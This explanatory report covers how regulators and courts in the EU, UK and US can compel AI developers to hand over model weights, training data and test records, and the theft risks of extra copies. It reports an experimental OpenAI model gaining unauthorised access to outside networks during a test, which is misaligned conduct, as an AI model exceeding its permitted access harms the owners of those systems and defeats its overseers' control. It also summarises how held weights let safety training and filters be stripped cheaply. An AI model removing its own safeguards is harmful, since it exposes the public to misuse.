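# Legal compulsion of AI model weights and training data, and the security risks it creates

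## What can be demanded, and why weights differ from documents

Governments and courts can require companies to disclose their records. A competition authority investigating a cartel can demand emails, a financial supervisor can demand a bank's risk calculations, and a judge can order one side in a lawsuit to show its documents to the other. A company that refuses risks a fine or, in some legal systems, being held in contempt of court. Most of these powers predate modern AI but are worded broadly enough to cover AI companies. One newer law, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), explicitly allows the Commission to require access to a model's weights. It has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

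Compelled access is access to a model, code or data that the holder must give under threat of a legal penalty. The holder is usually the developer, the company that trained the model, which EU law calls the "provider". The danger depends on what the authority asks for and whether a copy leaves the developer's control.

### The objects of a demand

Model weights are the numbers a model learned in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review guided by over 100 experts, defines them as the parameters that allow a model to process inputs and generate outputs. Someone who opens the file sees only numbers, so an investigator has to experiment on the model, by running it or probing its internal computations, to learn anything from them. A thief can run the model without analyzing the weights.

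Training data is the text, images, code and other material a model learned from. It shows whose work the developer used, whether it included personal information, and what the model could have learned about subjects such as pathogens. A thief could train a rival model on the data or sell any personal information it contains.

Source code is the instructions that programmers write. An AI developer has code for training the model, for running it, and for the product built around it. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reported that in March 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, accidentally published around 500,000 lines of product code from its programming tool Claude Code. The weights did not leak, but competitors could study the "harness", the software that gives the model instructions for using other tools and supplies some of its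 guardrails. Roy Paz, a security researcher who spoke to Nolan, thought that details of internal systems might help sophisticated attackers get around safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reported that the leak also exposed unreleased features and internal data on model performance.

Technical documentation describes how the developer built a model and which safety measures surround it. Test results record what the model could do, including which attempts at misuse worked. An authority will often start with these because the analysis has already been done. The drawback is that the company under investigation has frequently done it. A list of attacks that the developer has not yet fixed is also valuable to a thief, and documents that reveal a company's plans have commercial value. Nolan reports that a few days before the code leak, Anthropic had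 left close to 3,000 files open to the public, including a draft announcement of an unreleased model.

Usage logs record what people typed into a model and how the model responded. Unlike documentation written before release, they can show whether the model gave dangerous advice or reproduced a newspaper article. They also contain whatever users confided, such as symptoms, legal troubles or unpublished work. If someone steals the logs, most of the harm falls on users, who may never have heard of the investigation.

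### The forms a demand takes

Most legal demands take one of three forms, though names and details vary by country. A request for information is a letter with questions and a deadline. Some requests are voluntary, though a false answer can still bring a fine. With others, the company can also be penalized for not answering. An order to produce requires the company to hand over particular documents or other things. In an on-site inspection, officials visit the company's premises, search its files and systems, and question staff. They can often take copies.

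Subpoenas and civil investigative demands are American legal tools. A subpoena, which courts and many agencies can issue, orders a person or company to testify or hand over evidence. A civil investigative demand serves much the same purpose for an agency that has not yet sued anyone, and it can usually require written answers too. If the company refuses, the agency generally has to ask a court to enforce the demand, and the company can argue in court that the demand is too broad.

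Courts require each side in a lawsuit to show the other relevant evidence, a process American lawyers call discovery. The recipient of the evidence is therefore an opponent, perhaps a direct competitor, and judges commonly restrict who on the other side may see it.

### Production and inspection

Production means handing over a copy, while inspection means letting someone examine the original where the holder keeps it. Suppose an authority wants to know whether a model would help with a cyberattack once its safeguards are off. With production, the developer sends the weights and the authority tests them on its own machines. With inspection, the authority's experts run the same tests on the developer's machines and take away the results. Both can provide the same evidence, but production creates a second copy of the model that could be stolen from machines the developer doesn't control.

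The legal label on a demand does not determine whether the authority receives a copy. An "on-site inspection" gives it one if officials clone a disk. A developer may be able to satisfy an "order to produce" by letting officials examine the material in a supervised room, if the authority agrees. The EU regulation uses the term "access", which may extend to everything the developer's own employees can reach, but this need not include a copy, since employees can work on a model without taking one home.

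A demand for access to a model needs to specify more than the model's name. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, distinguish which part of a model someone can reach, what that person may do with it, and who the person is. A demand for "access to the model" specifies none of these, so it could mean permission to sample the model's answers or the much broader permission to fine-tune it (train it further on new examples).

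### How large the files are

A second copy is easy to lose because it is small. Each weight, or parameter, takes up a fixed amount of storage. For a model with one trillion parameters at one byte each, the sum is:

1,000,000,000,000 parameters × 1 byte = 1,000,000,000,000 bytes = 1 terabyte

Openly released models support this. Willison (2025), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, lists Kimi K2, a one-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 958.52 gigabytes. Its successor has 2.8 trillion parameters but takes up only 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. It needs less space per parameter because Moonshot AI stores the weights in a four-bit format, or half a byte each, according to the model's technical summary, *Kimi K3*. That accounts for 1.4 terabytes, and the remainder is probably overhead and parts that need higher precision. Developers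 of closed frontier models (the most capable models of their time) seldom publish parameter counts, so the calculation gives only a rough idea of those models' size.

Samsung sells a pocket drive in sizes of 2, 4 and 8 terabytes. The smallest, which cost £159.99 at launch, can hold either Kimi model. The drive's connection carries at most five gigabits a second, and at that rate a terabyte takes about 27 minutes to copy.

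Training data is far bulkier than model weights. It usually contains between 200 billion and 20 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) estimates 32 terabytes for the first training stage of SmolLM3, a small open model, at four bytes per token. At that rate, 20 trillion tokens would take up 80 terabytes. Common Crawl, the archive of web pages from which many developers start, holds several thousand terabytes. The size of training data would slow a thief but not prevent theft, since 32 terabytes fits on four 8-terabyte Samsung drives.

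The mixture of material in training data is the harder problem. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) points out that copyright protects much of the text on the web and that its creators rarely gave explicit consent to its use in training. One well-known collection, the Pile, included a set of pirated books. Web pages also contain names, addresses and personal disputes. Some of the material is hazardous. University of Oxford (2025) described an experiment in which researchers filtered unwanted knowledge out of the training text, trained new models on the rest, and found that the models did just as well on standard tasks. Such filtering complicates drafting a demand, because a developer that keeps what it removed has a sorted collection of the most dangerous documents it could find. A request for "all data collected for training" would include that collection.

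### What a thief gets with the weights

Stolen weights are a working product, unlike a stolen contract, which gives the thief information they must still find a use for. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, calls possession of the weights "functionally equivalent to having trained the model oneself", without the expense of hundreds of millions of dollars. Researchers at RAND, a research organisation, are more cautious. In a passage quoted in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), they write that weights could give a thief use of the full model at a tiny fraction of the training cost in some cases, though not all. The thief also needs software to run the model and enough computing power, but these requirements can be easier to meet than they sound. Willison relays a developer's report that a compressed Kimi K2 ran at a usable speed on two Apple desktop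 computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each, though serving thousands of users would take far more computing power.

Anyone who holds a model's weights can run it without most of its safeguards. Some safeguards are filters that the developer runs around the model to check its inputs and outputs. These are not in the weights file, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that anyone holding the weights can trivially disable them. Others are refusals that the developer trained into the model, which further training can remove. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists experiments in which one team undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing and another needed roughly a hundred examples. In May 2026 the Financial Times stripped the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes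 without specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026).

These were open models, well behind the frontier. *MAIAM* also cites a team that removed a closed model's protections through the developer's own fine-tuning service, so an attacker does not strictly need the weights. But a developer can't shut down a stolen copy as it can a service. Teaching a model harmful knowledge it never learned is harder than removing its refusals. Filtering harmful material out before training was more than ten times as effective against malicious retraining as defences added afterwards, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*. But a developer that never means to release its weights has less reason to filter its training data, because it can rely on filters on its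 service and on monitoring its users.

Nobody can recall leaked weights, either. This is partly true of documents, but a court can order a known recipient to return or destroy a document, and may bar a competitor from using it in its business. Such orders do little against an anonymous group or a foreign intelligence service. Hosting sites can take down public copies of weights, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that this deters casual users, but copies on private disks remain. When a developer fixes a flaw in a model it hosts, all its users get the fix at once, but the fix doesn't reach stolen copies.

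Stealing a model's weights matters less if a comparable model will soon be freely available, and downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only several months, according to the *Singapore Consensus*. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) puts the potential loss to a developer or a country much higher, at years of technological advantage, but the short gap between downloadable and closed models suggests that months is closer. Even a few months can be long enough to matter. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had identified vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. A thief with such a model could look for the same vulnerabilities while software makers were still fixing them. The thief could also use the stolen copy to rehearse attacks on the developer's live service without the developer seeing.

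### Why an authority might want them anyway

An authority that cannot look inside a model must trust the developer's account of it, and the developer has a financial interest in the answer. Tests through the ordinary interface are of limited help. The UK AI Security Institute writes that, for open models, such tests cannot assess the risks of a modified version, and it counts audits with full access as one of the two most important techniques it reviewed. The same limit applies when an authority asks what would happen if someone stole a closed model. In 2024 the NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, recommended that the federal government require audits of certain closed models where it has the power to do so. Kembery and colleagues add that excessive caution has downsides too, including delayed safety research and more power in fewer hands. A company that doesn't want to be examined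 can also use security as an excuse.

Each additional copy gives attackers another target. Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI systems, also handled data from model developers. Hackers allegedly took about four terabytes from it, and Tom's Hardware reports that information from the breach later helped outsiders reach Claude Mythos while Anthropic was restricting access to it. Mercor was a contractor, but a regulator, a court's expert or a law firm that receives a copy could also be attacked.

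The added risk depends on the custodian, who holds the copy or controls the place where it is kept. The developer's good security does not protect a copy held by an authority. For example, if a developer had a 2 per cent chance of losing the weights in a given year and an authority had an independent 5 per cent chance, the chance that at least one would lose them would be 1 − (0.98 × 0.95), or about 6.9 per cent. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. It also found that some developers had made no public security commitments. Inspection removes most of the authority's share of the risk, but some remains because inspectors bring laptops and learn passwords.

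## Competition, consumer and platform regulators

Competition authorities pursue cartels and companies that abuse a dominant position, consumer authorities pursue misleading claims, and platform regulators supervise the largest online services. When these bodies investigate software, they usually examine ranking, such as why a search engine places one shop above another. They have mostly relied on emails, logs and test results to do so. The laws they use cover business records, and the newer ones also cover algorithms and tests, but none mentions model weights.

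### From business records to algorithms

The European Commission enforces EU competition law under Regulation 1/2003. Article 18 allows it to seek "all necessary information" from companies, either by simple request, which a company may leave unanswered, or by binding decision, which the company can challenge in court.

Article 20 covers inspections. According to an explanatory note from the European Commission (2021), inspectors can examine business records "irrespective of the medium on which they are stored", take copies in any form and ask staff for explanations. The Commission could argue that a weights file is a business record. But nobody had such files in mind when the EU adopted the regulation in 2002, and inspectors who copied one would learn nothing from it without the computers to run it.

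The European Union's Digital Markets Act, adopted in 2022, is more specific. It regulates "gatekeepers", platforms so large that other businesses depend on them to reach customers. Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Microsoft are gatekeepers, and all three also train AI models. Under Article 21, the European Commission may require access to "any data and algorithms" and "information about testing", and may ask for explanations of them. Because the article covers "undertakings", meaning businesses in general, the Commission could also question an AI developer that is not a gatekeeper, provided it needs the answer for its work under the Act.

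The Commission must specify what information it wants when it demands information by decision, but the Act does not require it to specify which data or algorithms it wants to access, or how, when it demands access to them. It only has to give a purpose and a deadline. A company that thinks a demand for access is too broad therefore has to argue from the stated purpose. For example, if the purpose is to find out whether a shop favours its own products, search logs and a tool for running test queries may be enough.

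The Commission can fine a company up to 1 per cent of its yearly worldwide turnover for withholding access, and impose a further fine of up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. A company with a yearly turnover of €365 billion could therefore be fined up to €3.65 billion, plus up to €50 million a day.

Under Article 23 of the Act, inspectors may copy "books or records", but the wording for IT systems and algorithms is "access to and explanations on". A developer could argue from this difference that inspectors may study an algorithm on the premises but may not take it away. The Commission could reply that an algorithm stored in a file is also a record, and the text allows both readings.

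A copy given to the Commission may also reach others. The Commission can bring in outside auditors and experts, and Article 38 lets it exchange confidential information with national competition authorities. Article 36 forbids all of them to disclose protected information but sets no technical standard for storing it.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) covers illegal content and other risks on online platforms. The Commission supervises platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 67 lets it request information from them and from other businesses that may know about a suspected infringement. Article 69 lets its inspectors require access to algorithms and explanations of them. Prighter's *Implementation, cooperation, penalties and enforcement* reproduces Article 72, which lets the Commission order access to a platform's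 "databases and algorithms" as part of its monitoring. Such an order could reach training data if a platform trains its ranking system on records of what users clicked. The Act can also reach developers of frontier models through their services. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, which is above the 45 million threshold.

Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, observe that the audit rules in both Acts tend not to specify what form access should take. They simulated audits of two models, one predicting whether offenders would reoffend and the other whether people had health coverage, in which an auditor had to determine whether each model treated demographic groups equally. The auditor received either summary statistics alone or individual records, with or without the model's outputs. Trimming or anonymising the individual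 records could greatly increase the auditor's errors, so a regulator that accepts whatever version of the data a company finds convenient may reach the wrong conclusion. The remedy in these simulations was better data, and the auditor did not need to take the model away.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can require documents and information under section 26 of the Competition Act 1998, and it can copy the documents. Section 69 of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 also lets the CMA require a company with "strategic market status", meaning entrenched power in a digital market, to "perform a specified demonstration or test". The CMA can also make the company vary its usual conduct, for instance by showing some users a different ranking.

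This may be the most useful power for AI. Officials could write a set of prompts, order the developer to run a model on them and collect the answers, without receiving the model. But the company runs the test, so officials need a way to check that it used the right model and reported every result. The power depends on what the CMA has designated. When it designated Google's search business in October 2025, it included the AI summaries in search results but left out the Gemini assistant.

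In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces both competition and consumer law. Under section 20 of the FTC Act, it can issue civil investigative demands for documents, written answers, testimony and "tangible things". A hard drive is a tangible thing, so the wording does not obviously exclude weights stored on one. A company can ask the FTC to withdraw or narrow a demand before the dispute reaches a court, and the US Constitution sets outer limits on how much an agency may ask for.

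Section 6(b) of the same Act lets the FTC order companies to file reports or answer questions in writing, even if it does not suspect them of wrongdoing. In January 2024 it used this power to ask Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about their investments and partnerships in AI. The FTC often asks for supporting documents too, but a power to demand reports is a weak legal basis for obtaining a model. The FTC has also made companies delete models, but as a remedy at the end of a case.

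### What earlier cases needed

In 2017 the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service. The Commission proved what Google's algorithm did by examining its output on a very large scale. The evidence included 5.2 terabytes of search results, covering about 1.7 billion queries, in which even the highest-ranked rival service appeared, on average, only on the fourth page. These files were about five times the size of a one-trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter, so a regulator could store a model of that size.

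Australia's competition and consumer authority used similar evidence against Trivago, a website that compares hotel prices. Trivago's television advertisements suggested that it would help people find the cheapest rate for a room. The authority sued, and computer scientists gave evidence on how the algorithm chose which offer to highlight. In 2020 the Federal Court found that the fees booking sites paid Trivago for each click significantly influenced the choice. Trivago's data showed that in 66.8 per cent of listings the highlighted offer was not the cheapest. The court later imposed a penalty of A$44.7 million. Public accounts give little detail about the form in which Trivago supplied its material, but the case depended on the algorithm's inputs and outputs.

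Two Korean cases relied more on the companies' internal records. In October 2020 the Korea Fair Trade Commission fined Naver, the country's largest search engine, about 26.7 billion won. It found that Naver had repeatedly adjusted its shopping search to raise merchants on its own platform and lower those on rival platforms, and had simulated the effects in advance. Naver challenged the shopping decision up to the Supreme Court, where the parties disputed whether the changes were unlawful, since there was little doubt that Naver had made them.

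In 2024 the same authority fined the online retailer Coupang about 163 billion won. It found that between February 2019 and July 2023 Coupang had pushed at least 64,250 of its own products up the search results, and that employees had written reviews of its own-brand goods. Sales of the promoted products rose by about 76 per cent. Coupang also challenged the decision in court. As with Naver, the authority published findings on what the company changed and what happened afterwards, and announced no handover of a trained model.

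Deliberately boosting certain products leaves evidence, because an engineer writes a rule, someone approves it and someone measures the result. A neural network could learn from past sales to favour the same products without anyone writing a rule. An authority would then find no evidence in the company's emails and would have to test the model.

The Commission's investigation of X, the social network, is moving in that direction. On 17 January 2025 it made three demands under the Digital Services Act. X had until 15 February to submit internal documents about its recommender system, the software that chooses which posts people see, and about recent changes to it. X also had to preserve documents about future changes until the end of the year. Finally, it had to give officials access to some of its commercial interfaces, which let programs read posts directly, so that they could measure for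 themselves which accounts were spreading widely. The Commission did not announce any demand for the trained model.

In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million over its verification badges, its advertising archive and its treatment of outside researchers. The Commission had not yet published any finding based on its demand about X's recommender. In January 2026 it widened its inquiry to cover X's switch to a recommender based on Grok, the AI model made by X's sister company xAI.

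That switch makes it harder to separate "algorithm" from "weights". When Twitter (now X) published much of its recommendation code in March 2023, it withheld the training data and model weights. Readers could see how the program combined its predictions about a post, but they could not reproduce the predictions. If a neural network does most of the ranking, officials who receive only the code do not really have access to the algorithm. They must at least be able to run the trained model, which they could do on X's machines.

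French prosecutors also asked for X's algorithm, but in a criminal inquiry, where investigators have different powers from a regulator's. They suspected that X had manipulated the algorithm for foreign interference. In July 2025 X said that the authorities had requested its recommendation algorithm and real-time data on all users' posts, and that it would not comply. It called the inquiry politically motivated and objected that the experts it believed would examine the material were hostile to X. In February 2026 investigators searched X's Paris offices, and prosecutors summoned its owner, Elon Musk, and its former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, for interviews in April. By then the inquiry also covered material that Grok had produced.

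X objected partly to who would see the algorithm. Investigators could meet some of that concern by naming their experts in the demand and letting the company object to them in advance, though this would not persuade a company that rejects the whole inquiry. A search is a less precise alternative, since investigators may seize machines full of unrelated material and still not find a model stored in another country.

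### How EU courts limit broad demands

Companies can challenge the Commission's demands in the EU courts, and they sometimes win. In March 2016 the Court of Justice annulled a long questionnaire the Commission had sent to the cement maker HeidelbergCement, because it had explained its suspicions too vaguely. Without a clear explanation, neither the company nor a court could tell whether the information was necessary.

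In case T-451/20, Meta challenged the amount of material the Commission had demanded. In May 2020, while investigating how the company, then called Facebook, used data, the Commission ordered it to hand over internal documents that contained certain search terms. According to press reports, these included ordinary phrases such as "big question" and "not good for us". The company argued that the searches would return a great deal of irrelevant material, including employees' medical information and private details about their families.

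In October 2020 the president of the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, gave Facebook limited protection while the case continued. Facebook could set aside documents that were unrelated to its business and contained sensitive personal data. It had to send these to the Commission on a separate electronic medium, and the Commission had to put them in a virtual data room, a secure online space that only named people can enter. As few investigators as possible could go in, and an equal number of Facebook's lawyers had to be present, in person or remotely. The investigators chose the documents they considered relevant, and the lawyers could comment before any were added to the case file. If they still disagreed, Facebook could take the matter to a director in the Commission's competition department.

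The General Court dismissed Meta's challenge in May 2023. It asked whether the Commission could reasonably suppose, when it made the demand, that the documents would help it decide whether an infringement had occurred. The court held that a large number of irrelevant results did not make the whole demand unlawful, and that Meta had to show what was wrong with particular search terms. It also found that the data room sufficiently protected employees' privacy. Meta appealed to the Court of Justice, so anyone relying on the judgment will need to check the outcome.

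The data room was a sensible compromise for personal emails because it restricted who could read them and kept irrelevant ones out of the file. It would protect model weights much less, because the Commission would already have a copy before the room opened. Lawyers also cannot sort weights into relevant and irrelevant parts, as they can with emails. A better adaptation would keep the model on the developer's machines and apply the data room's rules to the test results that investigators want to take away.

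### The 2026 demands to AI developers

In July 2026, during a test, an experimental OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to several computer networks, including that of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. American authorities were already questioning OpenAI, but the incident led to a series of new demands.

Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the FTC sent civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. The agency wanted documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, and OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). Curi (2026)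 reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the FTC demanded testimony later that month from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies.

None of these reports mentions weights, but they come partly from an unnamed source and give only broad categories, so the 50 pages could still include a request for weights. However, the FTC is investigating whether the companies deceived consumers, so it needs to compare what they told people with what they knew. Incident reports and advertisements are more useful for that comparison than a model is. The FTC came closer to requesting the contents of models in an earlier demand to OpenAI, which the Washington Post published in 2023. It asked the company to describe its training data in detail, though a description is much less dangerous than a copy of the data.

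The FTC also plans to send demands to third-party AI organisations. If these include outside testers, the testers may hold records of successful attacks on unreleased models, and may have less money than the developers to protect those records or negotiate with the agency.

In June 2026 New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of a group of US states. According to Reuters' *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (2026), the subpoena covered subjects including advertising, the handling of health data and information about "deep learning models". Information about a model could mean anything from a short description to the model itself, though the other subjects suggest that the states were seeking documents.

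At the end of September, California served OpenAI with a subpoena in its investigation of the Hugging Face incident (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* says the subpoena seeks more detail about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose. Again, no demand for weights was reported. In November, California sued OpenAI over allegedly deceptive safety claims and models that could endanger the public (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

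Alabama's subpoena to OpenAI comes closest to demanding model weights. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced it in August as an inquiry into OpenAI's oversight and safeguards. Request 7 of *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) is for "all materials" relating to the unreleased model involved in the July incident. The subpoena doesn't define "materials", but it defines "document" very broadly, to include any record, however stored, and every "writing" as the Federal Rules of Evidence define the word. Under those rules, a writing can consist of numbers, so a literal reading of the definition would cover model weights, which are numbers in a file. OpenAI would also have to produce earlier versions of each document, which on the same reading would include the copies of a model that developers save during training.

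Alabama's delivery instructions suggest that the drafters were not thinking of weights. Alabama wanted most documents as images of letter-sized pages, with no more than 1,000 images in a folder. At 1,000 numbers to a page, a model with one trillion parameters would fill a billion pages. Databases were an exception, and OpenAI had to deliver them in working form, with any keys needed to review them. Alabama probably wanted ordinary business records about the model, although someone determined to obtain the model itself might try to argue that the database exception covers it.

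Even without the weights, the subpoena could bring dangerous material to Alabama. It required OpenAI to identify every account and credential involved in the intrusion, and to produce everything relating to evaluations that prompted its models to attempt advanced cyberattacks. Such files might contain working attack methods or passwords that their owners had not yet changed. Alabama asked for the files on discs or an external hard drive, with any passwords needed to open them, at its office in Montgomery by 14 September. The subpoena does not require the drive to be encrypted, and it sets no terms on who may see the contents.

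It does allow the attorney general's office to agree to a different form of production. OpenAI could use that provision to ask for written confirmation that Request 7 excludes weights and offer supervised inspection of the most sensitive test records. Alabama would lose little by accepting, because its stated questions are about what OpenAI's staff knew and which safety measures they had in place.

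## Data protection authorities

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how organisations use personal data, which is information about an identifiable living person. Every member state has an authority that enforces it. The GDPR gives these authorities access to "all personal data" but, like the competition laws, does not mention model weights. Developers train their models on text that contains names, addresses and opinions. If some of that information remains in the weights, an authority could claim access to the weights too.

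### Powers under the GDPR and British law

Article 58(1) of the GDPR lists the investigative powers of data protection authorities. Point (a) lets an authority order a company to provide any information the authority needs for its tasks, and point (b) lets it carry out audits. Under point (e), it can obtain access to "all personal data" and "all information necessary" for its work. Under point (f), it can obtain access to a company's premises, including "any data processing equipment and means".

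In point (e), the word "necessary" seems to qualify the information but not the personal data. An authority can therefore rely on the opening words to request a training dataset that contains personal data, but if it wants source code, it has to explain how the code would help. But under the GDPR's preamble, every measure should be necessary and proportionate, so a developer could still object to a demand for an entire dataset when a sample would do.

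"Access" again leaves open whether the authority may take a copy. Point (f) refers to national procedural law, so the answer can vary by country. French law, for example, lets the data protection authority's inspectors access computer programs and data and copy documents. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its yearly worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under the Digital Markets Act, the maximum fine for withholding access is 1 per cent of turnover.

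The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which new legislation replaces with the Information Commission, can send an information notice under section 142 of the *Data Protection Act 2018*. The notice can demand any information the ICO "reasonably requires" from a controller (an organisation that decides how to use personal data) or a processor (a contractor that handles the data for it). If the ICO suspects an infringement, it can send a notice to anyone, which could include a cloud company that stores a developer's models.

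The ICO can go further with an assessment notice, which under section 146 can require a controller or processor to admit officials to its premises, help them view information on the equipment there, and give them a copy "in such form as may be requested". Read literally, the section would let officials ask for a weights file on a hard drive. The company could appeal to a tribunal, where it would presumably argue that the ICO could learn as much by testing the model on the premises.

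The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added to these powers. Since August 2025, the law has made clear that the ICO can use an information notice to demand documents as well as answers. Since 5 February 2026, the ICO has also been able to call people to interviews and make a company commission and pay for a report on a subject the ICO chooses, according to the British government's *Data (Use and Access) Act factsheet*. The ICO can set terms for the report's contents and form. The company nominates an "approved person" to write it, but the ICO can reject the nominee, as Data Protection Report's *UK data protection reform* (2025) explains. The day before the interview and report powers took effect, an ICO official told lawmakers that they would allow it to demand technical reports on AI models, according to Hersey's *UK data watchdog to use new powers* (2026).

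For a frontier model, an expert's report may serve the ICO better than a copy of the weights, because the expert can study the weights on the developer's machines so that only the findings leave its premises. The ICO would have to set the report's terms carefully, since the developer pays the expert and a thorough report could itself describe ways to make the model reveal private information.

### Whether weights contain personal data

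In July 2024 the data protection authority of Hamburg, Germany, concluded that large language models store no personal data. It reasoned that a model breaks text into tokens, often only fragments of words, and learns numerical relationships between them, and that neither the fragments nor the numbers identify anyone. When a model produces a true statement about a person, it may have assembled the statement from probabilities, and recovering the original training text could take disproportionate effort. On this view, the GDPR applies to training a model on personal data and to the model's output, but not to storing the finished model.

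The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which the EU's national authorities sit, disagreed that December. It wrote in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which the Irish authority had requested, that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters. Information can relate to a person even when only a machine can read it, so the form of storage does not settle whether a model contains personal data. Some models plainly do, such as one fine-tuned on recordings of a person's voice to imitate it. For others, authorities must decide case by case.

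The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if, for every person whose data the developer used, there is an insignificant likelihood of anyone extracting personal data directly from the model or obtaining it through queries, even by accident. Authorities should consider all the means that the developer or anyone else, including people not authorized to have the model, is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology. A model that only employees can access may therefore pass where a public one would fail, though the risk of theft counts against both.

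Experiments support the EDPB and are difficult to reconcile with Hamburg's general claim. In 2020 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages of training text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including some with names and contact details. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues recovered more than 10,000 passages from ChatGPT with about $200 of queries, which is hardly a disproportionate effort. A model that repeats a long, unusual passage word for word must hold it in some form.

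Models tend to memorise text that appears many times in their training data, but the experiments do not show that they memorise all the data. They also generate false but plausible details about people. A developer could filter its data, remove duplicates and test the model well enough to satisfy an authority. But the developer of a model trained on much of the public web would have to show that the risk is insignificant for millions of people, most of whom it cannot name.

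### What the answer does to an authority's reach

If the weights contain personal data, they fall under the opening words of point (e). The authority can then demand access to them as it would to a customer database, but it must still act proportionately.

If the weights are anonymous, the authority has to show that it needs the model for its tasks. Checking a developer's claim of anonymity can be the reason. The EDPB tells authorities to consider direct access to the model when they evaluate such a claim, because someone who holds the weights can bypass output filters. Hamburg's view therefore narrows the authority's legal argument but doesn't prevent it from obtaining the weights.

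An authority may be able to find a breach of the GDPR without access to the model. The EDPB advises authorities to examine the developer's documentation, including its sources of training data, its risk assessments and the results of attacks it has tried on its own model. The developer carries the burden of proof, so if these documents do not show that it took effective measures, the authority can find that it failed to prove compliance, which is itself a breach.

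Authorities can get access to training data on either view, because the GDPR covers the names and addresses in it whatever happens during training. Which view is correct also makes little difference to point (f) for a chatbot in public use. The servers that run the chatbot process users' messages, which often contain personal data, so the servers are data processing equipment even if the model itself is anonymous. A developer has a better objection when inspectors want to examine a machine that holds only an unreleased model.

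Whether weights contain personal data also affects how an authority must protect a copy it takes. If they do, the authority must follow the GDPR's security rules, and a theft from its offices would be a personal data breach. On Hamburg's view that they do not, theft of the weights alone would not be a personal data breach, although the thief would have the same working model. The GDPR requires security "appropriate to the risk" to people, and that standard was not written for files that a foreign intelligence service might want.

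### How Italy and Ireland used the powers

Italy's authority, the Garante, was the first in Europe to act against ChatGPT. On 20 March 2023 a software fault showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It suspended the ban in April on conditions that included a clearer privacy notice and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training.

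According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the Garante meanwhile gathered evidence for its investigation through two requests for information, relying on point (e). In April 2023 it asked OpenAI how ChatGPT worked, what the company told people about their data, how it kept out children under 13, and what had happened on 20 March. In October it sent follow-up questions, some of them about checking users' ages.

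OpenAI answered in writing and supplied documents, including an assessment of privacy risks. It wrote that more than 99 per cent of the data for the first stage of training came from public sources such as Common Crawl. It also wrote that it could not exclude personal information from the start because the model needed some to learn how language works. The Garante's account of these exchanges records no request for the weights or for a copy of the training data.

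The documents were enough to support one of the main charges, that OpenAI had not identified a legal basis for training on personal data before it began. OpenAI's analysis of its legal basis was undated, and the first draft of its risk assessment dated from February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release. The Garante could not have learned this from the model. Written questions worked less well on technical matters. When the Garante asked whether OpenAI used particular techniques to detect names, places and dates in training text, OpenAI referred it to a general description of its safeguards. An inspector with access to the training code could have checked whether OpenAI used those techniques.

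In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision on 18 March 2026 because the Garante no longer had jurisdiction. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads cross-border cases. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as that establishment in February 2024, while the Garante's case was still open, so the case should have moved to Ireland. The court did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken the law.

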